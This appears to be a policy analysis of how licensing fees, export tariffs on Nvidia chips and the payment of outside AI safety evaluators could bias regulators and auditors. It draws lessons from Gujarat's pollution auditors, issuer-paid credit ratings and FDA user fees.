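Congress had objected from the start. Roll Call (2026) reported that in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licences to export certain chips, despite White House opposition. The inquiries increased in November, after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of an Nvidia customer, and that American officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence.

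On 12 November Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the committees that handle tax and trade, told the Commerce Department to keep all its records on the sales. They called the tariff an attempt to mask "an unconstitutional export tax" as a national security measure, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden and Neal Begin to Investigate Administration Scheme to Take Cut* (2026). In their letter they also asked about $26 million that Nvidia had donated to Trump's projects, according to Mint's *US Democrats probe Nvidia's China chip sales deal with Trump admin*. House Democrats opened a separate inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

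A week later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records. The export control act requires the Commerce Department to give licence information to the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committee on request. The office of Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had announced a demand under the same provision when the administration first said it would approve the sales.

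Huang testified in private on 1 December. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026) reports that members asked about the $25 million Nvidia gave towards Trump's White House ballroom a month before the H200 decision, and that he said the donation and the decision were unrelated. The committee heard Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. According to The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks said afterwards that Teter had warned the company it could not lawfully just hand over profits to the government, and that the administration had then devised the tariff as a workaround. This is an opponent's summary of closed-door testimony and deserves some caution, but it agrees with the White House's explanation in December 2025 that it would collect the 25% as a tariff when the chips arrived from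 Taiwan.

Meanwhile, legislators from both parties were trying to attach chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, so the government could not charge for licences to sell them there.

### The case that the tariff is illegal

The argument from the fee ban is that a percentage of sales is a fee and that the companies owe it only because they want a licence. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the administration has merely moved collection from the licensing office to customs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the words "in connection with" arguably cover a charge imposed under another statute if it relates to an export licence.

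The reply is that a tariff on imported chips is not a licence fee. The tariff might apply to some chips imported for use in the United States, and it would not apply to chips made in an American factory and exported to China, so it does not cover exactly the same chips as the licence. Section 232 also has a good record in court as a basis for tariffs. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that it allows a president to charge licence fees on imports. In February 2026, when the Court ruled that an emergency law does not authorise tariffs, it contrasted that law with section 232, which does.

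Those rulings establish that section 232 can authorise a tariff, but not that this tariff adjusts imports. The proclamation cites America's dependence on foreign chips as its justification, yet it exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, government use and any other use that the Commerce Secretary thinks strengthens the domestic supply chain. A chip that enters the country only to be tested on its way to China does not increase that dependence. Defenders could say that the tariff encourages companies to build export chips in America. That is a legitimate aim under section 232, but the tariff would take years to have any such effect.

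Opponents also cite the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. Under this clause, the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports, but it upheld a general income tax on a company that mainly exported because the tax did not single out exports. The government may also charge exporters a user fee that matches the cost of a government service. In 1998, however, the Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because it looked like a tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* A charge of 25% of a chip's value has little to do with the cost of testing it, and the administration does not appear to have called the charge a user fee.

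Routing H200s through American customs may have made the constitutional problem worse. H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China, and the Cato Institute thought the constitutional case against the payment was weaker for chips never exported from any state, although the statutory fee ban would still apply. H200s are exported from the United States, so the administration lost that argument under the Export Clause, but turning the payment into an import duty gave it an argument against the fee ban. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain on both points.

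The Export Clause would not apply to a revenue share on a domestic training licence, since nothing would be exported, but a more general limit on agency fees might. Dong cites *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court read a general fee statute as allowing agencies to charge for the cost of a specific service, but not to raise revenue. An AI regulator with only general fee powers would therefore struggle to justify taking a percentage of sales unless Congress had clearly authorised it.

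No court has ruled on these questions, largely because the companies that pay have little reason to sue. If Nvidia sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. Two shareholders sued Nvidia in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to company records. Dong lists others who might have standing, meaning a sufficient injury to bring a case: rival chipmakers, cloud providers that would lose Chinese customers, AI developers that compete with the Chinese buyers, and states whose tax receipts fall. The export control act shields most BIS decisions from the usual form of judicial review, but Dong thinks courts can still act when an agency breaks a clear and mandatory prohibition.

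A fee ban in a training licence statute would have the same weakness, because the developer that paid for approval would be the least likely to complain. The statute would need to give somebody else, such as a competitor, the right to sue.

### Whether the tariff obeys the ban's words and defeats its purpose

It helps to follow a single chip. Suppose an H200 is worth $30,000 when it leaves the factory.

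| Route | Licence for China needed? | Tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to a data centre in Texas | No | None, because domestic use is exempt |
| Taiwan directly to Germany | No | None, because the chip never enters the United States |
| Taiwan to an American laboratory, then to China | Yes | $7,500 |
| American factory to China | Yes | None, because there is no import |

The last route is the administration's best evidence that the tariff is not a licence fee. But the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any of the chips sold to China would be made in America, or whether the tariff would apply to any chips not bound for China. If neither happens, only companies using a BIS licence pay the tariff.

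Read narrowly, the fee ban does not cover the tariff. The ban applies to the submission, processing and consideration of an application, whereas the importer pays customs officers for bringing in a chip, and a company whose application is refused pays nothing. But this reading would also let BIS take half the revenue from every sale it licensed, as long as it billed afterwards, while a $100 filing fee would remain illegal. Congress is unlikely to have wanted a ban that permits such large charges but not small ones.

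If Congress meant the ban only to spare exporters the cost of applying, the tariff does limited harm, since applying is still free. If Congress also wanted security decisions to be made without regard to revenue, the tariff defeats the ban completely. The Congressional Research Service leaves the ban's purpose open and suggests that Congress could legislate on whether revenue should count in export control decisions, in case the existing ban does not already settle it.

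### The government's stake in approval

Suppose a company applies to sell $10 billion of chips to China and that every approved chip would owe the charge.

| Charge | Government receives if it refuses | Government receives if it approves | Gain from approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat application fee of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 15% share | $0 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 25% share | $0 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

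Of the three charges, only the flat fee leaves the government with nothing to gain from approval, but it would be illegal under the export control act. The percentage also affects every licence condition. If officials exclude a buyer they doubt, and that buyer wanted $1 billion of the chips, the Treasury loses $250 million at the 25% rate. Over time this could weaken customer screening, even if nobody approved an application just for the money.

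Any pressure on BIS licensing officers would come from the president, who negotiated the percentage in person and can cite the revenue it raises. Corporate tax already gives the government some financial interest in any profitable sale, but every company pays it at rates set by Congress, and nobody negotiates it while a licence is pending.

### Whether a security judgement should have a price

Supporters of the revenue shares say the government is taking a share of revenue from sales it would allow anyway. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent. If the chip is harmless, permission to sell it is a windfall for Nvidia's shareholders, and the public may as well receive part of that windfall. Huang called access to the Chinese market "a big gift". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive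 technology to China.

Politicians from both parties criticised the deal. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the government should not set a precedent that gives it an incentive to license such sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said the deal put "a price on our security concerns". Peter Harrell, a former official of the National Security Council, warned that agencies would issue harmful licences "because they want the cash". Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under President Biden, worried that companies would not get equal treatment.

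Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, disputed the claim that the H20 was harmless. In Export Compliance Daily's *US-Nvidia Chip Revenue-Sharing Deal Is 'as Clear as Mud,' Former Official Says*, he said the chip was still far ahead of anything China was known to be able to build, and that the deal "monetizes risk".

The supporters' argument works only if the government decided to allow the sale before it discussed money. There is some evidence that it did for the H20, since the administration announced the approvals about a month before the 15% share. The argument is weaker for the H200, because BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales and the President announced the permission and the percentage together. That does not prove that the money caused the approval, since Nvidia had lobbied for months and the administration also wanted a trade deal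 with Beijing. The prospect of revenue did not always lead to approval, either. Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" with a 25% charge on its more advanced Blackwell chips, but the administration never approved those.

The charge might be better defended as a price on risk, like a pollution tax, but the rate would then have to rise with the danger of the chip or the buyer. Trump's opening demands of 20% for one chip and 50% for the other look more like haggling than an attempt to price risk, and the proclamation sets the same 25% rate for a chip going to Tencent as for one going to a small university.

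The evidence does not show conclusively how much the revenue share influenced the decision to approve the exports, and outsiders have no good way to find out. This is a drawback of the arrangement, because even a sound approval will look as if it was bought. A revenue share on training licences would create the same suspicion.

### Wording that would close the gap

Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, drafted a broader ban in October 2025, before the tariff existed. The *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would stop the federal government from collecting "revenue-sharing, fees, or any other monetary arrangement" as a condition of a company obtaining or benefiting from an export licence. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to return any money already collected. This wording would probably cover the tariff, because nobody can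 lawfully send a Taiwanese-made H200 to China without first bringing it through customs. The refund would remove the government's gain but leave the company with both its licence and its money.

A training licence statute could borrow that language, with an exception for a fixed application fee so that the regulator can recover its costs. It should extend the ban to payments under any law that depend on the licensing outcome, including tariffs and taxes. Drafters could also require officials to ignore expected revenue when deciding on licences, as Congress has done with the communications regulator for some spectrum auction decisions.

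Even the broader ban would have covered Nvidia's $25 million for the ballroom only if the government itself had collected the money as a condition of the licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, Meeks said that the administration solicited the donation while it was discussing chip exports with Nvidia, but he offered no evidence that the licences depended on it. A rule against gifts while an application is pending would not require proof of such a link.

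## Who pays the outside evaluators of AI developers

A regulator that charges every applicant the same fee and gains nothing from approval may still approve a dangerous training run because it relied on a report that the developer bought. Suppose the regulator grants a training licence whenever an outside evaluator finds the developer's safeguards adequate. If the developer promises the evaluator $3 million for that finding and $1 million for any other, the extra $2 million has the same effect as a fee due only on approval. A ban that covers only payments to the government would not apply to it, and bribery law probably would not either, since the evaluator may not count as a public official.

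The developer can also influence an evaluator in subtler ways than paying a bonus. It can pick one known to be lenient, limit the scope of the work, or hire someone else next year. A payment rule for training licences therefore has to cover the people who produce the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the usual case that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal reviews, but warns that experts still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure. Unreliable tests make findings harder to check, so it matters more who paid for them.

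### Two standards in one bill

The FRONTIER Act treats two kinds of evaluator differently. Under the June draft, large developers would have hired government-licensed IVOs for both "audits and assessments", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives separates the two jobs.

The annual compliance audit in section 4(c) checks whether a large developer has followed its own published safety framework. Any competent third party with experience of frontier model safety can do it without a government licence. The section bans pay that depends on the results and forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. The bill does not define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares and loans, and it cannot cover the audit fee itself, but it is unclear whether it covers a large consulting contract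 between the two companies.

An IVO has a harder job because it must judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about that, so an outsider would have trouble telling an honest favourable opinion from one shaded to please a client. Yet section 5, which requires the developer to retain its own IVO, has no clause on conditional payment. Section 3(c) instead requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest and funding rules within 180 days of enactment.

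| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | IVO assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Question | Has the developer followed its framework? | Is the framework adequate? |
| Evaluator | Competent third party, no licence needed | Organisation licensed by the Under Secretary |
| Minimum frequency | Every year | Every six months |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned in the bill | Left to regulation |
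| Financial ties | Banned in both directions | Left to regulation, but the IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |

A very large developer has to buy both. The bill's explicit payment ban covers only the more mechanical task, and an official is left to decide later what payment rules apply to the task that involves more judgement.

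The Under Secretary could copy the section 4(c) ban into the IVO rules, or go further and cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client. But a much weaker rule might also satisfy the wording, which calls for reports on funding sources and self-audits of staff and leadership. An IVO that earned 90% of its revenue from one developer might only have to disclose this. The bill also requires each IVO to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry before it gets a licence. Since AI developers would be the IVOs' customers under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to decide how much of their money an IVO can take and still count as independent. This is a large decision to leave to an office that the bill hardly sets up, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

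The explicit ban in section 4(c) also leaves a gap, because it covers the current year's fee but not future contracts. Suppose an auditor charges a flat $4 million a year and expects to earn $16 million from the client over the next four years. If an unfavourable report creates a 50% chance that the client leaves at once, the report costs the auditor $8 million in expected income, twice the annual fee, even though the contract fully complies with section 4(c). A drafter could close the gap by requiring a fixed, non-renewable term of several years and making the developer get the regulator's consent before dismissing an auditor.

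Payment in kind raises a similar problem. Evaluators need access to models and large amounts of computing power, which a developer can provide generously or sparingly. The bill requires timely access to whatever is reasonably necessary, and an IVO must describe any material limits in its report. It is less clear whether free computing credits for an evaluator's other research would count as a payment under section 4(c), or whether a prosecutor could connect them to the result.

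### What happens to an IVO that gets it wrong

An evaluator that fears being sued for a careless report has a reason to resist its client. The July text largely removes that fear for licensed IVOs by making them immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed. The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance has not committed wilful misconduct.

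A reasonable argument for the immunity is that one catastrophe could produce claims far larger than any evaluator's assets, and few organisations would take the work if they faced that liability. But a negligent IVO would keep its fee and owe the victims nothing. The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations, though the fines in section 5 apply to developers. General federal law on false statements might cover a lie in a report to the Under Secretary but would not cover an opinion that was merely too generous.

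Most of the pressure on an IVO to verify models carefully would have to come from the risk of losing its licence. The Under Secretary's rules must provide for revocation if the models an IVO verified fail to reach acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it good reason to put its warnings in writing. The threat of revocation works only if somebody discovers the failure, and many dangerous weaknesses may never cause an incident. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only three or four IVOs and the largest developers needed one to comply.

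Some other provisions would make it harder for a client to control the result. An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot see the final version first and suppress it. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The text does not specify who would choose or pay the evaluator for this assessment, which would be a poor check if the same IVO did it at the developer's expense.

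The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on the market for IVOs, including how many are licensed, their capacity, threats to their independence from the industry and recommended changes. The first report is due within a year of enactment, but developers need not retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take clients. The GAO's first report would therefore come before any developer had to buy an assessment, when there would be little evidence about how IVOs treat their clients.

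The sponsors deliberately chose private evaluators. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for the June draft, calls IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" because they can use the same kinds of technology as the developers. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praises the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill licenses IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, which leaves room for methods to change.

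Agility is an advantage in a field that moves this fast. Competition is a more doubtful one, because the evaluators' customers are the companies they assess. Those companies may prefer the most rigorous evaluator if its approval reassures investors or insurers, or the most lenient one if all they need is compliance. The sponsors' model depends on the Under Secretary deterring leniency. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

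### State bills, Anthropic's draft and the White House deadline

Illinois's SB 315 covers outside audits of frontier developers and the auditors' pay and independence. In California, an early version of SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would have let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. The bill required conflict-of-interest rules that included reports on each organisation's board and donors. These reports would expose a developer that founded or financed a friendly certifier, but would not by themselves control the fees that clients pay certifiers. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

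The federal bill would determine whether states could add stricter payment rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A new state law that made developers pay into a common fund for auditors would probably fall under that ban. Trahan's planned revision would spare more protective state laws, so a state could argue that a common fund protects the public better than section 4(c) does. The payment clause and the IVO provisions could still change before she releases the full text.

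Anthropic's draft federal bill adopts the same principle as section 4(c). OpenAI has also endorsed compulsory outside audits, though not the whole FRONTIER Act, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The industry's willingness to accept a flat fee is useful but not very surprising, since the developer still chooses the evaluator under a flat fee.

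Every frontier developer faces the same SI Force deadline for hiring safety auditors, 31 December 2026. The deadline is likely to favour evaluators who already work with the developers, because it leaves little time to train new ones or investigate existing ties. It also raises the price of audits. The first contracts may influence later ones, so developers would do well to disclose the payment terms and any other work the auditor does for them.

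### The experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an outside evaluator comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system.

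Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee set in advance.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
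- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that made their clients appear compliant.

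Under the old system, about 29% of readings across the pollutants falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, which implies a rate of roughly 6%. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions among the worst polluters. A plausible explanation is that managers expected the regulator to learn the truth and thought it cheaper to clean up than to face punishment.

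Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution. The new system is therefore unlikely to have improved the reports merely by attracting more skilful or more honest firms, and the terms of employment seem to have mattered a great deal.

The experiment cannot show which of those terms made the auditors honest, because random assignment, central payment, the flat fee and the back-checks all began together in the same plants. Auditors may have become honest because the plant no longer paid them, because it could no longer choose them, or because they expected somebody to repeat their measurements. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed groups of plants that received some changes without the others.

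The accuracy bonus is a little easier to study because it began in the second year, which can be compared with the first. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it, and by then they also had a year's experience of back-checks. An improvement in the second year could have come from the bonus or from auditors gradually coming to believe that the checks were serious. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for any one part. It did not separately test a ban on conditional fees like the one in section 4(c).

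The package is also harder to apply to AI because no instrument can measure whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas a technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. A regulator could still back-check parts of an AI assessment and base an accuracy bonus on the results. For example, it could rerun a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, confirm that the developer stores its weights as the report describes, or give evaluators a model with a known hidden flaw and see who finds it. But the final judgement would remain a matter of opinion, and a bonus for agreeing with the regulator would reward evaluators for guessing its view.

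Back-checks also need people with skills comparable to the evaluator's. Gujarat had enough qualified firms and technical staff to assign and check hundreds of audits. Perhaps only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and their staff have often worked for such a developer.

### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

The bond market is an example of a regulated market that relies on reports bought by the companies being judged. Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a bond's issuer will fail to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging issuers.

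*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had already started doing so. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once it charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest. The study was not a randomised experiment, and other things changed in the bond market in those years, but the comparison with Moody's rules out many of them as explanations.

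Credit rating agencies had a reason to be lenient even without an explicit bonus for a good grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuer of a mortgage security could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one it liked, so an agency that was too strict lost most of its fee. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three largest agencies that they would charge for the preliminary review whether or not the issuer hired them. An AI developer could shop around in the same way by asking three independent verification organizations (IVOs) for an informal opinion and hiring the most encouraging one. A rule that covers only the signed contract would not cover these informal opinions, so the developer should have to report every evaluator it approached and pay for any preliminary work, whatever its conclusions.

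Congress considered a more thorough reform in 2010, when the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign an agency to rate each new structured security. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The Commission published its study in 2012 but never adopted an assignment system. Issuers who like choosing their evaluator will defend that right, and it would probably be easier to withhold it from AI developers at the start than to take it away later.

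### Three ways to pay for the evidence

**The developer chooses and pays.** This is the simplest arrangement, and the FRONTIER Act uses it for both audits and assessments. A developer can start the work when it needs to, hire specialists in the relevant risk, and pay the market rate for scarce experts. The main objection is that the evaluator depends on its client for future work, as the Gujarat auditors and the rating agencies did. Flat fees, long fixed terms and disclosure of other business would reduce this dependence but not end it in a market with five or six possible clients, because an evaluator that upset one might worry about how the others would react.

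**A pooled fund pays an evaluator whom the regulator assigns.** Developers would pay a levy into the fund regardless of any finding, and the regulator would draw an evaluator at random from a qualified list. The fund would pay a set fee high enough to cover a thorough evaluation. This comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The evaluator's fee would not depend on what it reported, and it would not need the developer's approval to get its next contract.

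The weakness of random assignment is the small supply of evaluators. If there are six licensed IVOs, three have recent ties to the applicant and two are fully booked, only one is left to draw. The wait could be long if that IVO lacks expertise in, say, biological weapons, and a developer paying for idle chips would have some reason to complain. The regulator could avoid part of the delay by assigning an evaluator when a developer registers, a year or more before it applies to train a model. It should also publish the draw, since an official who could steer assignments could use them to do favours for developers or IVOs.

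Under the SAFE AI Act draft and the American AI Security Act, the government would employ the evaluators. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the latter on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Federal bribery and gratuity law would also clearly cover evaluators who are government employees.

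The objection is that the government would struggle to hire enough experts at civil service pay, and that a shortage would slow reviews. The Gottheimer bill gives the government 30 days to finish a review, with a possible 30-day extension, after which the developer may release the model even if the review is unfinished. This protects developers from an understaffed agency, but it also means that a staff shortage can lead to approval by default. A company that wanted a lenient review could then lobby for a smaller agency budget instead of a more favourable report. For a training licence, it would be safer to keep the application pending and require the agency to explain the delay to Congress.

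A training licence probably needs more than one of these arrangements. Developers could hire and pay their own auditors for routine compliance checks, under the section 4(c) rule and with fixed terms. A pooled fund could pay for the assessment on which the licence depends, because that assessment leaves the most room for judgement and has the most money at stake. A small team of government specialists could then repeat a random share of the tests. Even if they repeated only 20% of the tests, an evaluator that falsified five independent results would have about a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked.

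## Fees that fund drug and nuclear regulators

A licensing regime has to pay the officials who read applications and the government specialists who recheck an evaluator's work. Two American regulators get much of the money for such staff from the companies that need their permission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, charges a fixed fee for each application and aims to decide by a target date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, bills most reactor applicants by the hour for staff time. Neither agency charges for the decision itself, but both collect annual fees that only successful applicants owe.

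### What a drug company pays

Before 1992, taxpayers paid for drug review, and the FDA often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of that year let the agency hire more reviewers with fees from drug companies. In return, the FDA promised to work faster.

In the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 when it submits a drug application that needs clinical data, and half as much for one that doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Once the drug is approved, the company also owes a programme fee of $416,857 a year for each product on the market. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company owes at most five of these fees for a single approval, or about $2.1 million a year.

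The FDA may refuse an incomplete application at the start, or it may review the evidence and decline to approve the drug.

| What the FDA does | Application fee | What the company owes later |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to file the application | Returns 75%, or about $3.45 million | A new fee if it applies again |
| Reviews the drug but does not approve it | Keeps all of it | Nothing to resubmit the same product |
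| Approves the drug | Keeps all of it | $416,857 a year for each product |

Free resubmission is a useful rule to copy. Because the FDA charges no second fee for a second review, it can't raise money by finding fault with applications, as it could if every new attempt cost another $4.6 million. It may have a slight reason to approve an application the first time to avoid the extra work, but it can also avoid that work by telling the company clearly what the application lacks.

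A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt from the application fee, and the FDA can also waive fees to protect public health or where they would be a significant barrier to innovation. A training licence would need similar waivers or exemptions for universities and new companies. The small-business test is safer to copy than the innovation test because it depends only on a company's size and history, which leaves officials less room to do favours.

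A company never owes the programme fee for a drug that the FDA refuses, so the fee resembles an outcome-contingent payment. Congress has largely removed any incentive this might give the FDA to approve drugs, because section 379h of title 21 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) sets each year's total fee revenue by a formula. The formula starts from a base amount and adjusts it for inflation, hiring, workload and reserves. The base for 2027 is $1.515 billion, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

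About four-fifths of the money comes from programme fees. Counting only the base amount, these fees would be spread across roughly 2,900 products. If the FDA approved one more, the fee for each of the others would fall by about $145, and the agency would collect the same total.

### Deadlines negotiated every five years

The FDA's promises about speed are in a "commitment letter" that it negotiates with the industry before each five-year renewal of the fees. Under the current letter it aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months of filing, which is 60 days after submission. The target for priority applications, which concern drugs that might be a significant improvement on existing treatments, is six months. (Some companies can also get the shorter target by using a voucher.)

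The FDA can meet a target by declining to approve a drug, and missing the target does not automatically approve it. Under the Gottheimer bill, by contrast, a developer could release its model once the government's time ran out. When the FDA is late, it has to report the delay to Congress and then face the companies at the next negotiation.

Fees have supplied roughly two-thirds of the money for drug review in recent years, and the FDA's authority to collect them ends in September 2027. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counted 127 sessions to negotiate the next agreement, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The FDA published the proposed commitment letter on 14 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). It held a public meeting in September, took comments until 16 October, and is due to send its recommendations to Congress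 by 15 January 2027, as Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains. Congress would then have to pass a new law.

The companies ask for more than quicker answers in these talks. The administration wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. By April the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for running them in the United States, though the terms were not yet final, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The discount would equal about 43% of the current application fee and would reward a company for where it did its research, which has no obvious connection with the cost of reviewing the drug. An AI fee could also come to serve a purpose unrelated to the cost of review, for instance through a discount for developers that build data centres in favoured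 states.

Patient and consumer groups had their own series of meetings with the FDA. At the seventh, on 20 May, they heard that the talks with industry had ended, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026). Companies that pay fees have considerably more say in this kind of consultation than the public, which gets only a hearing.

The biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) sees no threat to safety. It argues that the fees add to what Congress provides, pay for safety specialists as well as reviewers, and don't "compel FDA to take any short cuts". The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a think tank, credits the agreements with making reviews shorter and more predictable. Even if both are right, the deadlines could still make some decisions worse.

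### Whether the deadlines let through unsafe drugs

Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote about AI with Ezell, had studied this possibility in drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn worked out how close to its deadline the FDA had approved each new drug. They then looked for three signs of trouble after the drug went on sale: a safety withdrawal, a new "black-box" warning (the most serious kind a label can carry), and a manufacturer's decision to stop selling one of the drug's dosage forms.

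Once PDUFA introduced deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline also did worse than drugs it approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

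An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If manufacturers withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs have problems this serious, so the true effect on withdrawals might be small or very large.

The study was not an experiment, so rushing may not have caused the problems. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often, and also cause more problems afterwards. But some drugs in the comparison group had missed their deadlines, and those were presumably difficult too. If difficulty were the whole explanation, they should have had at least as many problems.

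FDA staff replied in the same journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the study contained data errors and that they found no statistically significant link in their own analysis. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut into the late discussion of a drug's risks. The link is therefore plausible and has some support beyond the disputed data, but its size is uncertain.

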